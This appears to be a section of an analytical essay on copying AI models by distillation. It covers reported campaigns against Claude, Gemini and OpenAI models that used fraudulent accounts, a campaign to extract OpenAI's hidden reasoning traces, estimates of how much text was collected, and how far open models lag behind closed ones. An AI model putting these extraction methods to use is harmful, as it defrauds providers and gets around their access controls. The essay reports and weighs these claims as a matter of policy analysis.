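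The checkable proofs make up for some of this. A copier can run the code and discard any proof that fails, without asking a mathematician. They can also hide a proof, have the student try to find its own, and use the checker to reward success. Long proofs contain many smaller results (lemmas), each of which can be a separate exercise. If the average proof had 50 lemmas, 325 proofs would provide about 16,000 exercises. The student could then practice on these and learn from its mistakes without further help from OpenAI's model.

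Most sciences have no equivalent of the proof checker. A student can try a million proofs overnight, but testing a million theories about ceramic tiles would require physical experiments on a very large number of tiles. Simulators built from accepted theories could be used to test some attempts, but not to show that a new theory was better than the ones used to build them.

Nobody seems to have published a model trained on the manuscripts in the two months after OpenAI posted them. Other developers may train on them without trying to copy anything, because they routinely collect new papers and code from the web. The manuscripts would then be a small part of the training data for many later models, and it would be hard to tell how much any of those models had learned from them.

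## Large-scale copying of commercial models and how far behind the copies are

Few people had a reason to rebuild AlphaMissense, because they could look up its answers. Companies that sell language models have much more to gain from copying a rival. In 2026, American developers and the US government accused several Chinese companies of copying American models on a large scale. Like a withheld scientist AI, the American models have closed weights, but their developers sell access to them, so a copier can ask them questions.

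### What the developers reported

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their models on the output of Claude, Anthropic's language model. It reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June Anthropic made the same accusation against Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from an American think tank, collects the figures from both announcements.

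| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it mainly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Agent skills, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding as an agent, use of software tools |
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | Agent skills, software engineering, long tasks |

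Alibaba's exchanges took place between April 22 and June 5, averaging about 640,000 a day. All the counts come from Anthropic, and SCSP cautions that nobody has independently verified them.

Some of these uses require access to the model itself and would be impossible with a fixed, published corpus. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and a developer can use such grades to reward its own model during reinforcement learning. MiniMax was still collecting Claude's output when Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half of its requests to the new model.

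Other American developers described smaller campaigns. Google reported one that sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes an attempt to extract the reasoning traces that OpenAI hides from its users. OpenAI first noticed the attempt in early July. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts on July 24 and 25. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI stopped the attempt.

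That is far less text than Anthropic reported, but reasoning traces are unusually useful for training. Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 examples with traces to make a model much better at math. If most of the 16,000 prompts had succeeded, the copiers could have collected many times that many examples in two days.

### The government's advisory

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint warning issued in September by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, names the same four companies along with StepFun and Z.ai. According to the warning, the six companies have together extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The skills they sought included software engineering, math, legal work, writing and acting as an agent.

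The agencies make a stronger claim than Anthropic about how much distillation helped. They call it the "critical core" of the six companies' development work, while Anthropic wrote that its rivals' progress depended on it "in significant part".

Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. It lists American models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in late September 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3 and R1, but Sonnet 4.5 is too recent even for the period they give. These inconsistencies are a reason for caution about the claim that distillation was the core of DeepSeek's work, though they don't show that the accusation is false.

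### The replies

The dispute had already become political in July, when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of stealing American technology. US officials claimed that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, to make its Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, joked that the company must have trained a leading model in 15 days, since Fable 5 had become public on July 1 and K3 had launched on July 15.

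Fable 5 had also been available for a few days in June, but Xian is right that nobody could have built K3 from it in that time. The last stage of training is much shorter, though. Muennighoff and colleagues finished theirs in 26 minutes, and MiniMax switched to a new teacher model within a day. So Moonshot could have used Fable 5's output to improve a nearly finished model, but the dates don't show whether it did.

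Several AI researchers called the accusations "political" or "reckless", objecting that the officials had given no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. OpenAI later blamed people working for Moonshot for a central part of the July campaign but, as CyberScoop noted, it also published no technical evidence for this claim. Anthropic did describe the kinds of evidence it used, such as request records that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but outsiders can't check those records.

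*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that the Chinese government threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to restrict Chinese models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers have themselves built products on Chinese open models, whose weights anyone can download.

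### How much text the copiers collected

Anthropic counted exchanges but did not publish their length, which makes the amount of training text hard to judge. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in response to Anthropic's February announcement, makes a rough estimate. It assumes that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens and multiplies this by the combined total for Moonshot and MiniMax:

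16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens

16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens

Interconnects rounds this to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. The assumed length per exchange is plausible for coding sessions, in which a model may read many files, but far too high for ordinary chat. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, the total would be 16 billion. Under the original assumption, Alibaba's exchanges would add roughly 290 to 720 billion tokens.

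Training Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped develop, took about 20 billion tokens of example answers in the stage after pretraining. The copiers could therefore have had several times what they needed for that stage. Even the low end of Interconnects' estimate is about 3,000 times the probable size of OpenAI's corpus of mathematical proofs. The copiers also chose which questions the commercial models answered.

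### How much it helped

Interconnects concludes that distillation from American models can speed up work on particular skills but is not a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' results. It says DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges probably had a negligible effect on its next model. Muennighoff and colleagues got large gains from 1,000 examples, but their starting model had little training in long reasoning. DeepSeek had already trained R1 to reason, so it had less to gain from more reasoning examples.

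Interconnects gives two main reasons for doubting that the effect is large. First, a teacher's text sometimes makes a student worse, and finding out which text helps is a research problem. Second, the best models now depend heavily on reinforcement learning, where most of the computing goes into generating the model's own attempts at a task, and a teacher's answers can't replace those attempts.

A June 2026 essay, *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that distillation is "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress. It accepts that a stronger model's text is a good way to start teaching a student model to reason, especially if the student sees it before the final stages of training. But it predicts that Chinese companies would keep making progress without access to American models.

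Anthropic and Lambert both have an interest in the answer. Anthropic supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and argues that the copying strengthens the case for them. Lambert develops open models, and companies like Anthropic forbid developers to train competing models on their output. The technical reasons in Interconnects are easier to check than Anthropic's claim about its rivals' progress, but neither gives a figure for how much distillation contributes.

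A copier who lost access to Claude or GPT could also use a different teacher. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best open models are now good enough to teach others. A student may have learned from several teachers, so it's hard to tell how much of its ability came from any one. No open model could substitute for a scientist AI that was far ahead of all of them, so that AI's published corpus would be more valuable to a copier.

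### Other people's conversations

A copier can also collect conversations that other people have had with a model. This is closer to learning from a fixed corpus, because the copier doesn't choose what those people asked.

The best-known early example is Vicuna, which a team from the University of California, Berkeley, and other universities released in March 2023. They trained LLaMA, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT. Training cost about $300. The team had GPT-4 compare several models' answers to 80 questions, and its ratings put Vicuna at about 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

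The result helped start the debate about imitation that Gudibande and colleagues took up two months later. Their imitation models, trained partly on conversations from the same website, had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. Style may have swayed GPT-4's ratings of Vicuna as easily as it swayed their crowdworkers' ratings. Vicuna is therefore good evidence that training on a fixed corpus of conversations can make a copy sound like the original, but not that it can give the copy the original's knowledge.

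Conversations are probably more useful to a copier now than in 2023, when most were short questions and answers. A record of a coding agent at work can include hours of attempts, error messages and corrections, which makes it more like a reasoning trace than a finished answer. The models that copiers start from are also much better. Martindale reports that American developers may find it fairly simple to stop companies from questioning their models directly, but harder to stop those that buy third parties' conversations.

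No published figures seem to show how much such text Chinese companies have bought or how much it improved their models. Buyers can still choose what to train on, for example by keeping only conversations about coding, and someone copying a scientist AI could select from the published corpus in the same way. But the corpus would probably be much less varied than conversations from millions of users with their own problems. If the developer let outside scientists question the system, their saved conversations could fill gaps in the corpus, even if the developer left them unpublished.

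American developers have some defenses that a publisher lacks. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to subtly change the answers they give to suspected copiers. Honest customers would still get normal answers. A publisher cannot single out copiers in this way because everyone reads the same published corpus.

### How far behind open models are

The progress of open models gives a rough upper limit on how long a commercial developer's lead lasts, since outsiders can study and modify these models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open models lag behind closed ones, using a combined benchmark score from the company Artificial Analysis. For each open model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

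Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model on December 3, 2026, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grew by a day each day after that because no better open model came out. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared models by the length of tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, and found a lag of about 4.4 months.

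The lag in cybersecurity appears to be longer. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the earlier GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks and one from November 2025 on longer exercises, so it was four to seven months behind. AISI's tests of earlier open models had found a lag of six to ten months.

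| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General benchmarks, best open model | 3 months |
| Raschka | General benchmarks, best American open model | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General benchmarks, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |

These figures may understate the gap. Interconnects argues that Chinese developers' approach to benchmarks makes their models look somewhat closer to the American ones than they are. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one set of benchmarks to compare models from different periods, because each benchmark reflects the abilities that mattered when it was made. An old test on which every recent model scores close to the maximum will show almost no gap.

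Open models lag further behind in cybersecurity, even though coding, a closely related skill, was a main target of the reported campaigns. This suggests that a copy can be close to the original on average but further behind in one dangerous field. A developer who withheld a model because of one dangerous ability would need to know the lag for that ability, which a general index doesn't measure.

### What else could explain the lag

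Chinese developers had much more to work with than their rivals' output, so the three months do not measure how long it takes to copy a model. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, list China's own computing power, researchers and data, and other help from abroad such as smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and the use of American models in research. They still single out distillation because its influence is plausibly large and it may be easier to stop than the other factors.

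The timing also fits poorly with distillation as the main cause. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the best closed models when it came out in July 2024, before the earliest campaigns in the government's advisory. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. By SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch AI's index, the American lead over China fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. So most of the catching up happened before or near the start of the reported campaigns, and the gap widened again during them.

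This doesn't rule out a large effect from distillation. Chinese companies may have used American output earlier without anyone noticing, and the gap might have widened much more without it. SCSP concludes that benchmark results can't separate China's own engineering gains from its gains from copying.

A clean test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the teacher's text, and compare the results. Researchers have done this with small student models, but nobody outside the companies can do it for Kimi or GLM. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open models and found that none of their developers had published the full recipe for the training data, so outsiders can't tell what share of it came from other models.

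Three months is probably too optimistic for someone who has only a scientist AI's published corpus. The Chinese companies could query the models they were copying on the skills they wanted, and they already had strong models and large training operations. They were also copying skills such as coding, where a computer can often check whether an answer works. The reported campaigns offer little evidence about copying the ability to form scientific theories.

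The starting date for measuring the lag would also be different. Raschka counts from the day a closed model became publicly available and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A scientist AI might work privately for a year before its developer published anything, and a copier could start only once enough of the corpus was public.
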